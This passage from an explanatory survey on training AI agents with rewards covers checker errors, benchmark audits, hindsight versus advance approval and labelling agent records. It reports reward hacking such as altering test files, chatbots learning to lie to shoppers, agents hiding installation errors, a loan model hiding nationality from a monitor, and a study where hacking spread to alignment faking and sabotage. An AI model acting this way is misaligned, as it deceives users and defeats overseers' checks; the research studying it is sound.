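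A fault in the software can look like a failure by the agent. In a project that trained a model to paint by writing code, the program returned a score of zero whenever it timed out while drawing the picture, so the agent was penalised for paintings that nobody had graded. According to Agentic AI Foundation, the developer fixed this by leaving those attempts out of the group.

### One score for forty steps

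*ReMaRL* (2026), a paper on training text generators, describes GRPO as giving every action in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose one of the two passing attempts at the pylint task took 40 steps, and the agent spent 15 of them on a file unrelated to the bug. Those 15 steps get +1.73, the same as the step that fixed the bug. A failing attempt might have been right except for one forgotten case, but all its steps get −0.58.

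Some of these errors cancel out. If one passing attempt and three failing ones open the irrelevant file, the advantages for that step add up to zero (1.73 − 3 × 0.58). If both passing attempts and only one failing attempt open the file with the bug, they add up to about 2.9, so training favours the useful step. The errors cancel only when several attempts contain the same step, and attempts at a long task soon diverge.

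Partial credit gives more information about individual steps. In an example from an NVIDIA guide for developers, a coding agent earns 0.1 for choosing the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing part of the tests and 1 for completing the task, and loses 1 for an unsafe action. NVIDIA warns that too many such rewards can teach an agent to earn partial credit instead of doing the task, and recommends starting with a pass-or-fail reward.

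### How a small error rate corrupts many rewards

A checker makes a false positive when it rewards a wrong solution and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), both are common in coding because test suites are incomplete and there are many correct ways to write a program.

When most attempts are wrong, even a checker with a low false positive rate can reward many wrong ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts are correct, and the checker passes all of those plus 5% of the wrong ones. It then passes 45 wrong attempts, so 31% of the attempts it rewards are wrong. With the same checker, that share would be much lower on an easy task, where more attempts are correct, and much higher on a harder one.

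| Correct attempts per 1,000 | Wrong attempts that pass | Share of rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 10 | about 50 | 83% |

A developer who tests the checker on easy tasks may therefore conclude that it is good enough, then use it on hard tasks where most of its rewards are mistakes.

Training can still work under these conditions, because correct attempts pass more often than wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi measure the remaining signal by

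$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

ρ⁺ is the false positive rate and ρ⁻ is the false negative rate. If the checker passes 5% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of correct ones, a correct attempt earns 0.80 on average and a wrong one 0.05. J is the difference, 0.75. When errors are random, theory predicts that the agent learns more slowly as J falls, learns nothing when J is zero, and learns to be wrong when J is negative.

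*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested the effect of random errors by flipping unit test results during training, then grading the trained models with the unaltered tests. In their review, Gupta and Joshi report that flipping up to 15% of results for whole groups of attempts lowered scores by less than two points, while flipping 10% for individual attempts lowered them by 3 to 4.7 points. In another study they review, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. A different model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

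Errors that the agent can learn to cause are much more dangerous because, like errors shared across crowd labels, they don't average out as independent errors do. In one set of arithmetic experiments, researchers made the checker wrongly pass answers that contained the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. A similar loophole that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it earned too little reward.

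### What happens with ordinary weak tests

Most of those experiments used errors that researchers had inserted. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead studied a checker with natural gaps. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained copies of the same small language model on 250 exercises, rewarding some copies using the original tests and others using the extra ones. Both groups had five runs of 400 training steps, with everything else the same.

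The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points. But when Zhang graded both versions on new exercises with the extra tests, the version trained on the stronger tests was only 0.2 points ahead. Based on the analysis, a gap above 0.75 points is unlikely.

The weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests. An audit under written rules confirmed real bugs in about 48% of these, so part of the apparent error came from the extra tests. The share of wrong programs that earned rewards didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, so the agent was rewarded for mistakes it would have made anyway.

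That is encouraging for developers with imperfect tests, but the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than current office agents, and wrote short programs rather than taking a long series of actions. A more capable agent that trains for longer has more chances to find and exploit gaps in the tests. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found audits of checkers for agents, but no studies of how those checkers' errors affect training.

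### Tests that experts wrote and experts reviewed

Experts checked the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but a later audit still found serious faults in many of them. The benchmark's tests came from real software projects, and expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, to produce the final 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

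The pylint task was among them. The programmer who fixed the bug added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. That name doesn't appear in the complaint, so an agent could make the diagrams show type hints correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name. OpenAI found tests that required specific details of this kind in 35.5% of the audited problems.

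Another 18.8% had tests for behavior that the task description didn't specify. For example, one change to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs in the same function, and its tests checked all three fixes even though the task description mentioned only one bug. Agents often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited the problems that its model found hardest, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be broken. The audit was also less likely to catch tests that accept wrong solutions, because those tests make a problem easier to pass and so less likely to be in the sample. Other evidence suggests that such tests are common. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a program searched for incorrect solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems, and for 28.5%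 of the problems it tried, it found one that passed the tests.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, then audited its 731 public tasks in July 2026. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each one separately. The review by agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

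Both benchmarks relied on tests written by people who knew the software, so poor programming skill is an unlikely cause. OpenAI suggests that programmers write such tests to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. Programmers can clear up an ambiguous request by discussing it with the people they work with, while the agent gets only the text. Someone building a checker for the calendar task would face a similar problem, because an assistant who knows the manager's habits may not notice that the instruction leaves them out.

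An impossible task wastes computing but does little other harm in training, since every attempt fails. An unfair task that the agent sometimes passes is worse, because training then rewards whatever produced the lucky guess. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model could work out one unstated requirement from what it remembered of the software's release notes. An agent trained on many tasks like that would learn to recall how people had solved them before, which doesn't help with new ones.

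### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the reward's designers did not intend. For example, an agent with access to the tests might rewrite them or find the answer in the project's history. This can start with a single attempt that happens to earn a reward, even if the agent wasn't looking for a way to cheat.

GRPO then gives that attempt a lot of weight if the task is hard. Suppose seven honest attempts at a difficult bug fail, and the eighth passes because the agent altered the test file. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, and training makes tampering more likely on the next task. If four of the honest attempts had also passed, its advantage would have been only +0.77. This fits a finding in Gupta and Joshi's survey that agents able to modify their own checker start hacking most readily when legitimate rewards are scarce. In one such experiment, a small model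 came to hack in 99.9% of its attempts while solving only 1.2% of the problems.

Hacking can also be less obvious, with no tampering with the checker. Agentic AI Foundation describes an environment in which a model had to write code that drew a pelican on a bicycle. The checker rewarded shapes that resembled a bicycle, and the model earned those rewards without learning to draw the bird, so the score no longer measured the task.

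In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its instructions, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims, pretended to share its developers' goals, and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study.

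Further training with human feedback on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent. One effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the bad behaviour no longer spread to other situations, which suggests that the spread depended on the model learning to do something it treated as forbidden.

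The researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the study is better evidence of what hacking can lead to than of how often it happens. The study also doesn't show that every checker error has these effects. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the MBPP study were honest-looking attempts with no cheating. Still, the hacking study gives developers a reason to care about hacking even on tasks where the lost accuracy wouldn't matter much. In a 2026 assessment of its models' behaviour in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour.

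### Better checks, held-out tests and human review

A developer can test a checker before an agent trains on it. For command-line tasks, Reflection ran a known solution five times and required it to pass every time, then ran a script that does nothing five times and required it to fail every time. These tests catch broken checkers, but not those that reject other correct solutions or miss a clever cheat.

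To find those, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using language models to test the checker for both kinds of error. One model looks for a valid solution that the tests would reject and, where practical, writes and runs it. Another lists what the instruction requires, then tries to write an incomplete solution that passes. For tasks that involve typing commands, another agent gets a list of known hacks and tries to earn the reward without doing the work. Reflection discards any task on which this agent succeeds.

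Adding more tests does not always improve the feedback, because the new tests can be wrong too. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added automatically generated tests to programming problems. For one problem, the new tests rejected many wrong solutions and almost no correct ones. For another, they caught a wrong solution but also made most correct solutions run out of time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the known correct solution. Developers therefore need both known correct and known wrong solutions to check each new test.

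Another approach is to hold some tests out of training and use them only for monitoring. If the reward keeps rising while the held-out score stays flat, the agent is probably learning something about the checker instead of the task. Zhang could measure the 8.4-point inflation only because the extra tests weren't used to train that version. But held-out tests don't help when they have the same gap as the training tests. If neither set checks whether the calendar agent read private mail, both scores will rise together.

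People can also review attempts that the checker passed. False positives occur only among passes, so this finds them much faster than reading attempts at random. In the example where 31% of rewarded attempts were wrong, someone who reviews fifty passes should find about sixteen false positives, compared with about two in fifty random attempts. NVIDIA advises developers to compare 50 to 100 scores with their own judgement before training begins.

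One review at the start won't be enough, though. If 1% of passes involve a particular hack, a sample of fifty has only a 39% chance of including one. Once training has rewarded the hack often enough to raise its share to 5%, the chance is 92%, so regular reviews can catch it while it is still fairly rare. Some failures deserve review too, particularly on tasks the agent never passes, because the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified were found in tasks like these.

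The reviewers have to be able to tell a real fix from one that merely passes the tests. A crowd worker could learn to spot a deleted test, but finding an untested case in working code takes a programmer. Automated reviewers may also miss such cases. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers named tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the most common fault for 9.4% of the tasks. The figure in the agent-assisted review was 4.1%.

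## Should people judge an action before or after its consequences are known?

The manager's assistant could check the agent's invitation to Dmitri while it is still a draft, or wait until after the meeting and say how it went. If she checks the draft, she has to predict whether the time will suit everyone. She can avoid predicting by waiting, but by then any harm is already done, and the agent may have affected what she gets to see. Researchers disagree about which kind of judgement agents should learn from, partly because they worry about different failures.

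### The case for judging results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue that rewards should come from what an action causes. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert scores an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it. An expert who scores a health assistant's advice this way has to predict whether it will work. Advice that would work but sounds wrong to the expert gets a low score, and the agent learns to stop giving it. Silver and Sutton conclude that prejudgement usually caps the agent's performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the rater underrates.

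Silver and Sutton's example of an agent that went beyond human data is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. For less clearly defined goals, Silver and Sutton suggest measurements such as a user's resting heart rate, a language student's exam results or the strength of a new material.

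Silver and Sutton also accept human feedback, as long as the person has experienced the result. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, and someone who took an assistant's advice about a headache can say how much it still hurts. They expect such reports to lead to better help than an expert's opinion of the recipe or the treatment. If they are right, people without expertise can be qualified to give feedback, since a person can judge a cake without knowing how to bake.

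Somebody still has to decide which measurements matter. In the approach Silver and Sutton sketch, a neural network combines signals from the environment into a reward that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's reports of how satisfied they are adjust how the network combines the signals. A small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of automatic training.

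A long-standing objection from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is that an agent can raise any of these signals in ways the user wouldn't want. A fitness assistant could increase the step count by nagging a user who is ill, or by making the tracker count steps that nobody took. Using the user's satisfaction to choose among the signals doesn't help much if a capable agent can exploit all of them, and the agent can also raise reported satisfaction through flattery.

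Developers usually deal with such problems by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. This works while they can see what went wrong and undo it. An agent that was good enough at planning might treat their corrections as an obstacle and hide what it was doing, and a better reward would then come too late. This worry applies more to future agents than to one that books meetings. It isn't an argument for prejudgement as such, because an agent can also learn to exploit an expert's advance approval.

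### How a simulated outcome removes a reason to lie

People's predictions are a particularly weak basis for feedback when the agent can influence them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A user talks to the chatbot, decides what to buy, and later finds out whether the purchase was good. Developers usually collect a rating at the end of the conversation, before the user finds out.

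Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as the sum of the rewards that follow the conversation, with later ones counting for less. The value of a conversation then depends on whose picture of the world is used to predict those rewards:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H}\left[EU(s)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s)\right]$$

Here s is the state of the world when the conversation ends, such as which televisions really have an 8K screen, and EU(s) is the user's expected utility in that state. The foresight value averages over b^H, what the user believes after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value averages over P^W, the predictions of a world model, which simulates what happens next. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing the user's beliefs, without making the user better off.

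In the shopping experiment, utility ranges from −1 to 1. A user who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys something that doesn't meet their requirement gets −1. For a suitable purchase, utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,000 and $1,250, buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1 and buying the other gives 0.8.

Suppose a user needs an 8K television, but none of the three on offer is 8K. The chatbot could falsely say that Option A is the cheapest 8K set. If the user is 90% sure this is true, the foresight value of buying Option A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8.

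| What the chatbot tells the user | What the user does | Foresight value | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A is 8K | Buys Option A | 0.8 | −1 |
| None of them is 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

A user who rates the chatbot straight away is likely to rate the false claim well and the truth poorly, so training on those ratings teaches the chatbot to lie. If the user first learns that the television isn't 8K, they will rate the lie badly. In an example from the study, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the options were 8K, while one trained with hindsight said that none were.

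Making real shoppers live with bad purchases would be slow and ethically awkward, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome. After the user decides, the world model predicts what happens, and the evaluator sees that prediction before giving feedback. Developers can keep the chatbot's claims from influencing the world model, for example by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The simulation may still be wrong about the television, but the chatbot's lies can't make it less accurate. According to their analysis, this holds even if the simulated outcomes come from the chatbot's own world model.

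The protection works better for claims about the world than for advice. The conversation still affects what the user buys, so a chatbot could learn to steer people towards products that the simulation overrates. If the world model always predicted that extended warranties pay off, training would reward the chatbot for selling them.

### Testing hindsight on a simulated shopper and on people

The training preferences in this study came from a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which served as the shopper, the evaluator and the world model. Each shopping task offered three products, each described by a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full table, including which entries were unspecified, but the shopper had to ask the chatbot for this information. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation for each kind of task.

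When the simulated shoppers gave feedback immediately, their satisfaction rose steadily during training but their utility fell below zero. When they saw part of the outcome before giving feedback, both measures rose and utility became positive. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and advised students on courses showed a similar pattern.

A separate study with 200 people, recruited online, checked whether the trained chatbots had the same effects on real users. It used ten shopping scenarios, with ten people for each chatbot in each scenario. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

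| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome (first row), so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with the utility they actually got.

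The participants tested the finished chatbots and didn't supply the training feedback, so the study doesn't show how well training would work with real evaluators. The consequences were also mild, since a participant who chose badly only learned that an imaginary television lacked a feature. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so if a chatbot had wrongly told them that no product met their requirement, their second rating couldn't have reflected the mistake.

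### When the evaluator never sees the mistake

Judging an action by its consequences works only if the person judging sees them. An agent that works through software produces a lot of output that nobody reads, and it can sometimes choose what appears in the log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches an agent when the person judging sees only part of what happened.

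They assume that the evaluator fills the gaps with a belief B about what probably happened, and judges each attempt by its average value under that belief. If G is the true value of an attempt and O(s) is what the evaluator sees of attempt s, the value that training learns is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

The sum runs over all attempts s′ that the evaluator considers possible. Two attempts that look the same to the evaluator get the same score, no matter how much they differ.

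In the paper's main example, an agent has to install software called CUDA on someone's computer. The agent can install it normally, install it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. The evaluator reads only the log. A successful installation produces the same log message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the log has no entry for CUDA, either the agent skipped it or the installation failed and the agent hid the error.

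The following numbers are invented to show how the problem arises. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 6. A failure with an error message is worth −2, because someone has to fix it. A hidden failure is worth −4, because someone has to find it first. Skipping the installation is worth 0. Installing normally is the best choice, with an average value of 2 (half of 6 plus half of −2).

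When a log contains nothing about CUDA, a trusting evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and scores the log −0.4. A suspicious evaluator thinks the chance is 80% and scores it −3.2.

| What the agent does | True value | Value to the trusting evaluator | Value to the suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
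| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.4 | −3.2 |

The trusting evaluator's feedback trains the agent to hide errors, while the suspicious evaluator's feedback trains it to install normally. With these numbers, the result switches when the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a successful installation or a hidden error. Adding more trusting evaluators wouldn't help, because they would make the same mistake.

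Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In Lang and colleagues' second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can turn on a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. An evaluator who assumes that no message means the agent did nothing will still reward the agent for turning on the log. The researchers call this "overjustification". They use "deceptive inflation" for behaviour that makes people overestimate the agent.

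They assume that the same events always look the same to the evaluator and that training has unlimited comparisons. Suppose the policy that looks best to the evaluator isn't among the truly best ones, and a truly best policy doesn't look best. They prove that the first policy must then show at least one of the two problems relative to the second. This can happen even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

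A developer who knew what evaluators tend to assume could correct for it. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck, since the feedback had left more than one answer possible. In the CUDA example, a success looks the same with or without hidden errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the evaluator would mind the hiding. In practice, nobody knows evaluators' beliefs exactly. Letting the evaluator inspect the computer, at least for some attempts, would often be simpler, and the researchers mention mixing full observations with partial ones that take fewer resources.

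### Did RLHF teach models to convince people of wrong answers?

People can also miss a mistake when they have all the information but too little time to use it. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It used answers and short programs from two small language models, so it is stronger evidence about evaluators than about agents.

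In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and answering questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Each model answered 250 questions in each task, before and after training with RLHF.

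| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved more of the output after training, but the models were hardly more correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical paper, reports a change in correctness of −1.8 for the general reward model. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted also rose, from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward model made for the question task. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passage, and that the programming model wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests.

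The researchers simulated human feedback for the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. This reward agreed with people's judgements nearly as well as people agreed with each other. But it also resembles the weak checkers described earlier, so the programming result might reflect a bad checker as much as bad human judgement.

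Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to hack. When they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They describe their own evidence as only partial, and they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

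Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that evaluators with relevant experience can accept many wrong answers when they have three or ten minutes to judge them, but the measurements are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes this worse. The shopping study is better evidence for that claim, although its feedback came from a language model and its shoppers, unlike Wen and colleagues' readers, could not check what the chatbot told them.

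### The case for approval in advance

In the examples so far, later information has improved feedback, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that it can also make an agent more dangerous. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method from Google DeepMind.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. A single-step hack is one bad action that scores well, such as the false claim about the television. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that wouldn't have earned the reward separately, such as disabling an alarm and then doing what the alarm was there to detect. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages multi-step hacks because each action gets credit for the rewards that come later. At step i, it looks for the action that maximises

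$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

MONA drops the later rewards and adds an approval term:

$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate before seeing what happens. The agent can therefore learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see how each step helps.

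In one of the experiments, for example, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program, which is scored on those same tests. A second language model checks whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. Suppose the second model gives thorough tests and trivial tests the same score of 0.9, and the program then scores 0.5 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones.

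| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training adds the two rewards together, so it favours trivial tests. MONA uses only the 0.9 reward when it trains the test-writing step, so trivial tests have no advantage. In the experiment, ordinary training produced trivial tests and programs that scored well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the good ones. Both methods used the same rewards, and nobody told the MONA agent that trivial tests were a problem.

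A second experiment used loan applications. A language model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality.

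The monitor may have had little to do with this behavior, even though the agent appears to have learned to evade it. The researchers once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, so that the model scored higher for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid the information in its tone. They think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. The agent could earn twice the reward by using one box to block the camera and then pushing both into the hole. It learned this trick with ordinary training but not with MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reanalysed the published results and confirmed hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary training and 0% for MONA.

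Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on results. In the loan task, they based their approval of each rewritten application on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. The agent soon learned to write in a tone that led the copy to use nationality, and the hack returned. They present this as a direct problem for hindsight feedback, including the kind in *RLHS*. An evaluator who saw only that the loan decisions turned out well would have approved of the rewritten applications that led to them.

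### What advance approval costs

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because it isn't trying to maximise the total. This is a benefit when the extra reward would come from trivial tests or a blocked camera, but a loss when the agent would have found a good plan that the overseer couldn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but later turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Silver and Sutton want agents to find moves like this, while Farquhar and colleagues worry about agents whose plans are just as hard to follow but harmful.

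How well the agent performs also depends on how good the approval is. In the camera task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated near-perfect approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, which a developer wouldn't normally have. When they added noise to the approval, the agent had to consider more future steps to do well, which made hacking more likely. Even with a lot of noise, though, there was a range of future steps for which the agent did the task without hacking.

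Approval may work much less well when a model has to learn it. In small pilot runs, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced the ideal approval with a model trained to predict it. The best version never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% for ideal approval. The lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that mostly fails to push the box anywhere will rarely cheat either.

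A human overseer can be shortsighted too. Raters in the simulated house, for example, might penalise an agent for moving books out of its way. MONA would make that mistake more harmful, because no later reward for reaching the right book could correct it.

### Where each kind of judgement works

The two sides are mostly right about different problems. Hindsight can fix the false claim about the television, but MONA can't, because the lie earns its good rating in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't solve this kind of flattery. Hindsight can't fix the loan agent, because the agent gets better results by breaking the rule against using nationality.

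Judging results works best when the agent can't influence how they are measured. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a strange move that leads to a win was good. The pylint task comes fairly close to this if the agent can't reach the hidden tests, although those tests can still be unfair or incomplete. When the agent writes its own tests, the final score is much less informative. A similar problem arises when a manager learns about her meetings only from her office agent's own reports.

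The person judging also has to see the result while it is still useful. A double booking shows up the next morning, but a badly worded contract may cause no trouble for years, so asking a lawyer beforehand is more useful than waiting. For an action that can't be undone, such as emailing a confidential file, waiting makes sense only in a practice environment where the email isn't really sent.

Timing also affects how much skill the judge needs. Someone approving a step in advance has to know its likely consequences. The manager's assistant may know that a meeting straight after the board meeting always starts late, and can reject the invitation before it goes out. A crowd worker couldn't predict that, but could check the attendance record afterwards and see that the manager arrived twenty minutes late. When the results are easy to see and hard to fake, developers can use less skilled judges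 by waiting. Advance approval needs experts, and it helps little when even they can't follow the plan.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the agents of the time. They recommended watching for reward hacking and correcting it instead, because developers could probably still catch it before it did serious harm. They made an exception for training that rewards an agent for satisfying a monitor. If later rewards also depend on what the monitor is meant to prevent, the agent may learn to hide its reasoning from the monitor. Neither the record nor a good result will then show the problem.

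## Who can judge a long record of an agent's work?

Suppose a manager asks her agent to move Friday's team meeting to the afternoon, tell everyone invited, and update the agenda. The agent reports that it has done all three. To check this, a labeller has a record of 34 tool calls, the text each one returned, and the agenda before and after.

Several things went wrong. At step 6, the search for people on the invitation returned five names, its maximum, so the sixth person heard nothing. At step 19, the agent overwrote notes a colleague had added with the new agenda. At step 27, it deleted another team's booking, which looked like a duplicate of the meeting.

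The labeller can find the lost notes by comparing the two versions of the agenda. To spot the missing person, they need to know the search tool, and they can learn that the deleted event mattered only from the other team's calendar. The agent mentions none of this in its closing message. If the calendar software then sent the other team a cancellation, that isn't in the record either.

### The result, every step or the first mistake

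A developer can ask the labeller whether the attempt succeeded, whether each step was right, or where the first mistake was.

| Question | What the labeller has to do | What training gets |
|---|---|---|
| Did it succeed? | Check the calendars, the sent mail and the agenda | One label for all 34 steps |
| Was each step right? | Read all 34 steps | A label for every step |
| Where was the first mistake? | Read as far as step 6 | Steps 1 to 5 were fine and step 6 wasn't |

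Judging the result usually takes the least work if the labeller can inspect the final state, but the label doesn't show which step to change. Labelling every step does show this, but the steps after a mistake are hard to label. Writing to five people at step 8 was sensible given the list of five names, but it followed from an earlier mistake, so one labeller may mark it right and another wrong.

Asking labellers for only the first mistake avoids that argument, and an expert who finds the mistake can also supply the right action, as in DAgger. But the overwritten notes and the deleted booking get no label, although both were unrelated to the missing name. Labellers also save no time on an attempt without mistakes, because they must read all of it.

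*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much time and money it takes to label every step. The paper comes from Patronus AI, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems. Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging logs marked every error in 148 records of agents that answered research questions or fixed bugs in code. For each error, they noted its location, its type, the evidence for it and how much it mattered. This took 30 to 40 minutes per record, and four rounds of checking by machine learning researchers brought the total to nearly two hours. The annotators earned $12.66 per record, or about $19 to $25 an hour. They found 841 errors, and only four records had none.

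The researchers' evidence for high agreement is weaker than it looks. Reviewers changed the labels on only 5% to 6% of the individual model and tool calls they checked, but most calls contained no error, so there was little to change. They made roughly one change for every five or six calls that did contain an error. Reviewers are also more likely to accept a label they are shown than to choose it independently. Nobody checked the agents' claims against sources outside the record.

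Language models did much worse at finding the errors. The best one tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the place and the type right 18% of the time on the research questions and 5% of the time on the coding tasks. These models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The gap between judging how well an attempt went overall and finding its errors may persist in newer models. On the research questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with people's, but it located only 20% of the errors.

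### Experts, rules and models on the same attempts

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected expert labels for 1,302 attempts at web tasks, such as buying a product or updating a schedule in office software. The six experts knew the tasks and websites from their own research on web agents. They saw the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning at each step, and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress.

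A second expert relabelled one agent's attempts on one of the five benchmarks, and the two experts gave the same success label 89.3% of the time. If both were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each would have been correct about 94% of the time.

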